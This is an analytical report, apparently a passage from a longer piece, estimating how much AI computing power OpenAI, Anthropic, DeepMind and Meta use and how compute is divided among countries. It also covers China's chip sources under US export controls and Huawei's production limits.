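- **Added in 2024, 400 MW.** Nearly all of this would have gone to Hopper chips. Dividing 400 MW by 1,454 W gives 275,000 chips and brings the total to 378,000 H100e. The full model gives 386,000.
- **Added in 2025, 1,300 MW.** If two-thirds went to Blackwells, that is 870 MW ÷ 2,090 W, or 416,000 chips worth 1.05 million H100e. The other 430 MW would run 296,000 Hoppers. The total comes to 1.73 million H100e, against 1.74 million in the full model.

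OpenAI's whole fleet needed about 1,940 watts per H100e at the end of 2023, 1,550 a year later and 1,090 at the end of 2025. The capacity added in 2025 needed about 960 watts per H100e. Most of the improvement came from the typical new chip changing from the A100 to Hopper and then to Blackwell.

The biggest risk to the estimate is that OpenAI meant facility power. Epoch AI gives this a 10% probability, partly because it would put OpenAI at just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, which looks too low given its spending. A longer deployment lag would also lower the estimate, since fewer Blackwells would have been running by December.

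Spending gives a second estimate that doesn't depend on power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI works out how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year and divides that rate by the hourly price of renting a chip. For the end of 2025 this gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, about 30% above the power estimate, which still falls within the spending estimate's range of 297,000 to 773,000.

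Rental prices provide another check on these figures. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100e during 2025, it averaged about 900,000. Dividing $16.3 billion by that average and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives $2.07 per H100e-hour. One-year H100 rentals cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, and by August 2025 new three-year contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. An average of $2.07 is a bit high but plausible for a company that had signed many of its contracts earlier.

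These estimates probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the estimates by up to 25%. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from those services, but it has received none since April 2026. It never controlled the chips and couldn't have moved them to research, so there is a good case for leaving them out. Anthropic pays for the compute when cloud companies sell access to its models, so Epoch AI counts that compute as Anthropic's.

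### Why DeepMind and Meta are hard to pin down

Google and Meta own enough chips to supply the largest lab in the world, but neither discloses how many go to its lab. For DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplies three numbers:

5.0 million H100e owned × 69% running × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The 46% is mostly guesswork. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. DeepMind's Gemini models use part of that half, because businesses buy access to Gemini through Google Cloud. Gemini probably used less compute than Anthropic's models did, since Anthropic sold more to businesses. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of the cloud half at 35% (range 20% to 60%) and its share of the other half, which also runs search, advertising and maps, at 57% (range 40% to 80%). Averaging the two gives 46%.

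The evidence for the internal half is indirect. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent nearly $17 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. But that line also covers salaries and some legal and philanthropic costs. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the chief financial officer's figure, because it would leave only 10% for consumer use of Gemini, search, advertising and everything else Google runs internally.

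DeepMind's overall share of Google's computing power could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Google probably had 3.4 million H100e running, so the uncertainty in the share alone puts DeepMind's total between 1.1 and 2.3 million H100e, which covers most of the published range.

Meta's AI lab has to share chips with the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Those systems are now large AI models too, and they support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but some of that money pays for things other than AI, so it doesn't show what share of the chips the lab gets. Later that year, Meta spent heavily on hiring AI researchers and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI estimates that the lab uses 33% to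 80% of Meta's running chips, with a median just over half, and adds about 90,000 H100e for capacity that Meta may have been renting from cloud companies.

### Anthropic's mixed fleet

The estimate for Anthropic relies on OpenAI's guess, in a memo to its investors, that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Roughly half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt. Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs provide about 977. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, or 1.19 million H100e in total. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the total by only 15%.

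Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi make a total of this size plausible. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus had about 470,000 H100e and the Mississippi campus about 200,000, and Anthropic probably used most or all of both. Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the total. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI paid, although OpenAI's memo puts Anthropic's power at nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's. Much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, and Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's chips. The memo's figure for Anthropic may also be too high.

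Amazon has since disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, well below the 2 to 3 million in Epoch AI's sales estimates. Chips waiting for installation may explain some of the gap. If the sales estimates are too high, the ownership figures overstate Amazon's compute.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 with a one-quarter lag, and slightly more than half of the 12 million running with a two-quarter lag. But the longer lag also reduces the number of chips Google and Meta had running, which lowers the estimates for their labs. With those lower estimates, the five labs used about 5.7 million H100e, or 47% of the 12 million. Epoch AI similarly concluded in May 2026 that the five together probably used less than half.

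The same companies' other businesses use much of the rest. If the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab are about right, Google and Meta had more than 2.5 million H100e running for recommendation systems, search, advertising and Google's cloud customers. Those customers include Anthropic, so the labs' total already includes some of this compute.

Cloud companies also rent chips to smaller AI developers and to businesses that run open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. Other chips generate images and video or support research in biology and robotics. Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of how chips are used, and Epoch AI can't say whether hyperscalers use more of their compute for cloud customers, their own labs or their other products.

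OpenAI used between 11% and 15% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, depending on the assumed lag, and its share had been growing.

### The labs' contracts in late 2026

No estimate for late 2026 is yet as careful as the one for 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. New chips do more work per dollar, so Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to more than triple. But rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so any capacity OpenAI hadn't already contracted for costs more.

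In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If OpenAI filled all of its new capacity with GB300s, it would have about 5.3 to 6.4 million H100e.

OpenAI's longer-term plans are much bigger, though most of the planned capacity doesn't exist yet. OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company leased another campus in August, planned for 10 GW. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation that put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. OpenAI had given investors a figure of about $600 billion in February,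 though that figure may not have covered the same things.

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the main ones:

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | Only if Broadcom defaults |
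| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach or for undelivered capacity |
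| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | In part, if Lambda can't lease the building |

The amounts aren't strictly comparable, because some are minimums and others are maximums. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, and more than $20 billion for AMD chips. Its commitments for compute and infrastructure total about $901 billion, with about $71 billion due within a year, according to its final prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

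Actual spending is far smaller but growing fast. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports about $5 billion more in the third quarter. Some suppliers have to borrow to buy the chips, and Anthropic warned investors that the capacity it has ordered "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

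The Broadcom leases will also make ownership harder to track. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), a company created for the deal borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom backs the debt. Google designed these TPUs but doesn't own them, so counting every TPU as Google's will no longer be accurate.

### Renting from a rival

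When a lab rents compute, the owner keeps the chips and runs the building, and the lab runs its own software on them. A cluster that trained xAI's Grok models can therefore run Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic can rent from an unusually wide range of owners because its software works on Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 280,000 H100e. SpaceX still owns the chips, but in estimates of use they now count towards Anthropic instead of SpaceXAI. Even after losing Colossus 1, SpaceXAI had up to 1.1 million H100e by the middle of the year, because SpaceX was expanding Colossus 2 quickly.

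Google has its own lab and more chips than anyone else, but it also rents chips. It agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs starting in October 2026. If these are Blackwells, they equal about 280,000 H100e, and the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the price of long contracts in August 2025. Part of the difference is probably a premium for getting many chips quickly and being able to cancel on short notice.

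By October, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expected in December. At Google's price, that would pay for about 940,000 H100e. Elon Musk's chip counts from late September, reported in Heffernan's *SpaceX* (2026), work out to about 1.7 million H100e across the two Colossus sites. Anthropic may therefore soon use more of SpaceX's compute than SpaceX's own lab does, although the filing doesn't give the number of chips and SpaceX is still adding chips.

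Anthropic also depends on rivals other than SpaceX. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both rent it chips, sell access to Claude and develop competing models. Their contracts with Anthropic run into the 2030s, but from early 2027 either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel their contract on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX did, Anthropic would have to replace a large part of its compute in that time.

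## How compute is spread across countries

About 72% of the AI computing power supplied worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI published these shares in *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, after combining customs records with data on domestic production. The shares are based on where the chips went, regardless of who owns them.

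### From customs records to national shares

Most countries make no AI chips, so nearly every chip they have crossed a border and left a record. In outline, the calculation for each country is:

hardware that stays = imports + domestic production − exports

Domestic production matters mainly for China, whose own chips don't appear in its import records. Customs records mostly list dollar values, so, as with sales revenue, an analyst still has to work out how many chips the money bought and how fast they are.

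The first difficulty is telling AI hardware apart from other goods. Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, whose six-digit codes are the same in every country, and no code at that level covers AI chips alone. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, approximates trade in AI hardware by adding up three codes for servers, server boards, and parts such as graphics cards. The total excludes laptops but still includes ordinary servers and cards for video games. It came to $272 billion in the first half of 2025, more than two and a half times Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware in the whole fiscal year ending in January 2025.

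A narrower trade code can miss most of the chips. The United States has a ten-digit code for GPUs, but the imports recorded under it are far smaller than TSMC's output of Nvidia chips would suggest. De Soyres and colleagues think this is because many GPUs arrive inside cards and servers. Import records also undercount chips in general. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chip production, yet its recorded chip imports of $40 billion are 3% of the world total.

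Two countries can also record the same shipments under different codes. In July 2025, the United States and Taiwan each reported about $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes combined. The United States recorded most of it as servers, while Taiwan recorded more than the United States did under each of the other two codes. Adding the codes together removes this discrepancy but gives less detail about what was shipped.

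When chips are assembled into servers in a third country, import data counts them twice. Suppose Taiwan sends $100 million of boards to Mexico, where a factory builds them into servers worth $130 million and ships those to the United States. Imports add up to $230 million, and Mexico appears to receive 43% of them, though none of the chips stay there. Subtracting exports gives Mexico minus $30 million, the value of the parts and labour added there, so an analyst has to know to set the figure to zero. This is a large part of the trade. According to *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of all US trade in goods for building and running AI infrastructure.

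Re-exports cause the same problem even when no assembly is involved. UN trade data treat Hong Kong and mainland China separately, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong counts as an export twice. Subtracting exports corrects for this only if the transit country records them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Whether the missing $3.2 billion of servers is counted in China or Malaysia depends on whose records the analyst uses.

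### Three figures for China's share

The American share has been rising. According to Epoch AI figures reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60% to 63% of new AI computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Chip companies sold roughly 7 million H100e before 2025, 13 million in 2025 and 11 million in the first half of 2026. Weighting the yearly shares by these sales gives 72%, which is consistent with the overall figure. On the same totals, the United States had received about 22 million H100e by mid-2026, China about 3 million and all other countries together between 5 and 6 million.

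Other estimates put China's share at 15% or at 5%. They count different things:

| Estimate | United States | China | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs records, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | Computing power supplied to each country, including Chinese-made chips | Who owns or uses the chips |
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | Known AI supercomputers in each country | 80% to 90% of the world's AI computing power |
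| Epoch AI, ownership, end of 2025 | 71% for the five hyperscalers alone | Just over 5% | Chips sold to companies based in each country | Smuggled chips, and where the chips are |

The American figures of 72% and 75% describe different dates, so they don't confirm each other. Going by the yearly shares, the customs method would have put the United States at about 65% in March 2025, ten percentage points below the estimate by Pilz and colleagues. Their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the total, so it could be wrong in either direction. It probably overstated the American share, because it captured very large clusters best and most of those are American. De Soyres and colleagues add that the Chinese entries are a lower bound, because little information about Chinese systems is public.

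Others often repeat the figures without mentioning that limitation. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, wrote that the United States "currently controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute" and charted the shares without saying how much of the world they covered.

Smuggling may explain most of the difference between the 5% and 10% estimates of China's share. Epoch AI counts a chip as Chinese-owned if a company based in China appears to have bought it legally, which covers Huawei's chips and the slower models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export rules. By this count, Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or just over 5%. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by then, which would raise China's share to between 8% and 9%. Its low and high estimates, 290,000 and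 1.6 million, would raise the share to about 7% or 13%. Smuggling can explain the difference only if the customs method counts smuggled chips. It can count those that appear in China's own import records, as the servers from Malaysia seem to.

The ratio between the United States and China also depends on whether computing power is counted by location or by ownership. By location, the United States has about seven times China's AI computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a ratio of roughly 16. Counting by ownership would give a similar ratio, because the five hyperscalers' 71% share alone is about 14 times the Chinese companies' share.

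China's share of AI compute looks bigger when measured in chips or gigawatts than in computing power. It received an estimated 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of their computing power, so the average chip there was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, puts Chinese companies' share at about 5% in H100 equivalents (H100e) but 11.5% in gigawatts, because their hardware needs more electricity for the same work.

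### A ranking full of unbuilt sites

Chip companies had sold only about 12 million H100e worldwide by mid-2025, yet TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world with 23.1 million. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, repeated that figure as though the country already had the chips. The ranking, which is based on Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters, also gives the UAE just 188,000 chips. Each would have to be as powerful as 123 H100s, while a GB300 is about as powerful as 2.5.

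The ranking includes planned sites, and four clusters that Epoch AI marks as planned account for almost all of the UAE's total. The largest, at 20 million H100e, is the second phase of a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that is due in 2030. That figure is a very rough guess based on the power capacity and the completion date. Two phases of OpenAI's Stargate UAE add 2.5 million and 250,000, and a smaller project adds 55,000. Stargate UAE is part of the 5 GW campus, so the ranking probably counts some of the same capacity twice.

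Planned sites also explain the totals of several other countries:

| Country | Total in the ranking (H100e) | Planned sites in Epoch AI's list (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 22.8 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.2 million |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| United Kingdom | 120,000 | 110,000 |

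About half of the 39.7 million H100e for the United States appears to come from one possible Meta campus, which Epoch AI describes as a rumour and rates unlikely. China ranks seventh, with 400,000 H100e, because outsiders know little about its plans. Counting only clusters that existed in May 2025, China ranked second.

On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site's current compute as zero. It projected the equivalent of 253,000 H100 chips in December 2026 and about 2 million in early 2028, though the latest satellite image it used was a year old.

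### Europe, the Gulf and everyone else

Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6% to 7% in early 2025. Its list of European AI data centres suggests that the share may be lower. The listed sites should reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 GW at the start of that year and would have 66 GW by the end if capacity grows 2.2-fold a year, as the forecast assumes, so Europe's share would be about 3%. The list leaves out general-purpose data centres that also hold some AI chips, which may explain part of the difference.

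Most of Europe's AI compute is now in the Nordic countries. If companies build most of what they have announced, Europe will have almost 21 GW by 2031, with 37% of it in France and 9% each in Norway and Germany. Announced projects of a gigawatt or more in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to almost 24 GW, but few of these projects have made much progress.

- **Gulf states.** SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that the UAE's 2025 agreement with the United States allowed for 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, of which G42, a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi, would keep 20%. Saudi Arabia's Humain planned to start with 18,000 GB300s, or about 45,000 H100e.
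- **India.** The largest project in Epoch AI's 2025 list is a 1 GW data centre that Reliance Industries is planning in Gujarat. Epoch AI guessed from its power capacity that it would hold about 450,000 GB200s, or 1.1 million H100e, and gave 2027 as the planned date.
- **South Korea.** One planned 3 GW site provides nearly all of the country's total in the ranking. The 13 South Korean clusters in the data have only about 20,000 recorded chips between them.
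- **Japan.** Epoch AI describes Japan, long a leader in scientific supercomputing, as playing a marginal role in AI clusters.
- **Malaysia.** A guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* said that Malaysia had been adding around 3 GW of data-centre capacity within a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for Chinese companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced GPUs there through a cloud company, according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*.

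Data centre counts are easier to find than compute estimates, but they are a poor substitute. La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos* takes its counts from Stanford's AI Index: 529 sites in Germany, 449 in China, 222 in Japan and 153 in India. Germany ranks above China because a small server building counts as much as a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips.

Most countries have no AI data centres that outsiders can rent. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers associated with the University of Oxford, looked at where cloud companies offer AI chips. According to Mreža's summary of their analysis, *Globalna AI računalna središta*, 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI models, and only 24 of them have the kind of compute needed to train advanced ones. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* gives 32 host countries. Either figure leaves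 about 160 countries with none. The count doesn't measure how much compute each country has, so a country with one suitable cloud site counts as much as the United States. It can also miss private clusters that companies or governments keep for themselves.

### What hosting is worth when the owner is foreign

Governments that want more AI compute at home mainly fear losing access to it. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department restricted access to the model for people in other countries and foreign nationals in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Anthropic took the model offline altogether.

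More data centres in Europe would not have kept that model available there, because the order applied wherever the model ran. Domestic chips help in such a case only if the country has another model to run on them, either its own or an open-weight one. Domestic chips could also give a government bargaining power. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies would "think twice" about cutting off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute.

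That argument depends on ownership, because hosting alone gives a country much less control. A host government can tax a foreign company's data centre, regulate it and, in an extreme case, shut it down. But the company decides who uses the chips, and it must also obey its own government. At Stargate UAE, the chips probably belong to G42, so the UAE will have more control over them than Portugal has over the British-owned chips at Sines. Even so, OpenAI uses the chips, and G42 needs American permission to buy more.

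The first argument for relying on allies and markets is the cost of building more compute in Europe. Europe 2031 proposes that Europe reach 15% of the world's compute by 2031, which would be about 56 GW instead of 21 GW. At Stargate UAE's projected cost of $37.9 billion per gigawatt, the extra 35 GW would cost about $1.3 trillion, or about $1 trillion if the forecast's gigawatts include cooling and other overheads. Under the plan, American AI companies would provide part of that investment, but the chips they paid for would be foreign-owned and would add little to Europe's bargaining power. European owners would also remain partly dependent on American companies, which design more than 95% of the world's AI chips.

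Renting has worked well for some very large users. OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses mostly on other companies' chips, and ByteDance can use hardware in Malaysia that it couldn't legally import into China. Epoch AI notes that current US export rules generally permit such arrangements, but a rule change could end them. How much a country should spend on its own capacity therefore depends largely on how likely it thinks it is to be cut off, and on whether it would then have a good enough model to run.

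Most of the countries with no AI cloud sites cannot afford to build at the scale of the largest projects. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE alone is projected to cost $7.6 billion. These countries can realistically do two things: build a small domestic cluster for sensitive work, which could run open-weight models, and sign contracts with suppliers in more than one country. Spreading contracts this way offers limited protection while nearly all the suppliers use American chips.

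## China's sources of compute and the effect of export controls

Chinese companies get AI compute by importing chips under US licences, buying chips made in China, buying smuggled chips, and renting chips in other countries. At the end of 2025 they owned a little over 1 million H100e from licensed imports and Chinese production, and smuggling had probably added more than half that amount. Their use of rented chips has grown quickly since then.

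| Source | Estimate | Period | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed Nvidia chips delivered | 75,000 to 96,000 H100e | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Nvidia's revenue |
| Huawei's chips | 880,000 H100e | Production in 2026 | Memory supply |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100e (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Total through 2025 | Court cases and resale markets |
| Chips rented abroad | About 1.2 million H100e | November 2026 | Known data centres and their likely tenants |

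The rows cover different periods, so they don't add up to China's stock.

### Licensed imports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its rules have changed almost every year:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the controls to slower chips, more tools and more countries |
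| December 2024 | BIS adds the fast memory used in AI chips |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but abandons it in May before companies have to comply |
| April 2025 | BIS requires licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts imports of the chip |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to China if the US government gets a 25% fee |
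| January 2026 | BIS starts to review H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies |

The 2022 rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the 2023 revision replaced this test with performance density, which compares a chip's processing power with its size. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth before April 2025, but the H20 does arithmetic so slowly that these chips provided only about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s (220,000 H100e). The customers paid about $82,000 per H100e, more than twice the price of an H100.

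The H200 is a much better chip. It does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory. BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bits per number

At 8 bits, an H100 or H200 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 system scores about 40,000, so BIS still normally refuses to license it. Exporters must also certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, and they can ship China at most half as many of a given chip as they ship to US customers.

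Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Tencent got approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000. If suppliers had delivered all the approved chips, China would have gained about as much compute as Huawei is likely to produce in 2026.

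Few of the approved chips arrived. None had by May, and in July a Commerce Department official said that very few had shipped. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). At 2024 prices of $25,000 to $32,000 each, that would be 75,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved. In November, Nvidia said that it had stopped these shipments but didn't give a reason.

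Conflicting US and Chinese rules had already made Nvidia's H200 chips hard to sell in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, US regulators required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware mostly for their operations abroad.

### Why Huawei can't make more

Huawei produces about 80% of the computing power that comes from Chinese-designed AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Nvidia will ship. Even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, its total is only 6% of Nvidia's.

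The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and keeps it supplied with data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before the US restrictions took effect. Huawei used up much of its share in 2025 and will probably finish it in 2026. Epoch AI therefore estimates Huawei's output from the memory it can get:

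| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |

The last column adds up to 867,000 H100e, close to the published estimate. Only about a seventh of that total comes from chips with Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled HBM is speculative, because it relies on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue, but chips with smuggled HBM make up only a small part of the total.

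Huawei is also limited by its manufacturer, SMIC, which can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, the tools that print a chip's circuits. As a result, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Huawei could make its chips larger to fit more transistors, but larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would work at the same defect density.

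For the Ascend 950, Huawei instead made each of the chip's two processor pieces smaller, at about 400 square millimetres, down from about 665 in the 910C. If the density of defects stayed the same, that would raise the share of working pieces from 18% to 35%. But the new chip has only about two-thirds of the 910C's rated computing power. In December 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had predicted such a step backwards, as The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reported. He argued that the 910C was as good as it was because Huawei had illegally obtained parts from Taiwan and South Korea.

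If Huawei used only chips with Chinese-made HBM, it would produce just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output, because it would have less memory and get less computing from each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei could with that memory. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but the gap in computing per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead.

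The 1% figure is best read as a scenario because it excludes smuggled HBM and chips that use other memory, such as the 950PR. Those chips make up more than 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Huawei's published plans don't include more of them, but the company could change its plans if HBM stays scarce.

### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, provides rare evidence of Chinese chips in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site had 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power in August 2026. The first AI building started up by June 2025 with 19,000 H100e, a second by May 2026 and a third by August. A fourth should bring the total to 104,000 H100e by the end of 2026, and a fifth to 141,000 in early 2028.

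Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that satellite images suggest four buildings at one site, including one that wasn't yet running, have enough cooling for 286 MW. That estimate is plausible because the site's substation can supply 304 MW and its backup generators 230 MW. The mix of chips is less certain. Epoch AI inferred from Huawei's sales that it is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

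Horinger has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. It gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,240 at OpenAI's Abilene site. China has plenty of electricity to make up for some of this inefficiency, but Huawei would still have to make far more chips to fill a site with as much computing power as Colossus 2.

### The case for faster progress

*Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Futurum, argues that China is only one generation behind in HBM, while Epoch AI puts it two generations behind. Futurum says that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026 and plans to make the next generation, HBM4, in 2027. Even if Futurum is right, China's supply also depends on how much HBM CXMT can make. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start about 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by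 the end of 2028, and Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output already includes that growth.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth than on computing power. In 2028, the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM should provide memory bandwidth equal to 3.2% of what Nvidia ships, about three times the equivalent percentage for computing power. Counting them in H100e could therefore understate how useful they are for inference. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones.

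Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and a system planned for late 2026 will link up to 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. But such a large network can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well the system handles congestion.

Software is another weakness of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's engineers couldn't get a training run of DeepSeek's R2 model to finish on them, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. Chinese labs may help fix such problems as they use more Ascends, since they find the bugs and have good reason to report them to Huawei.

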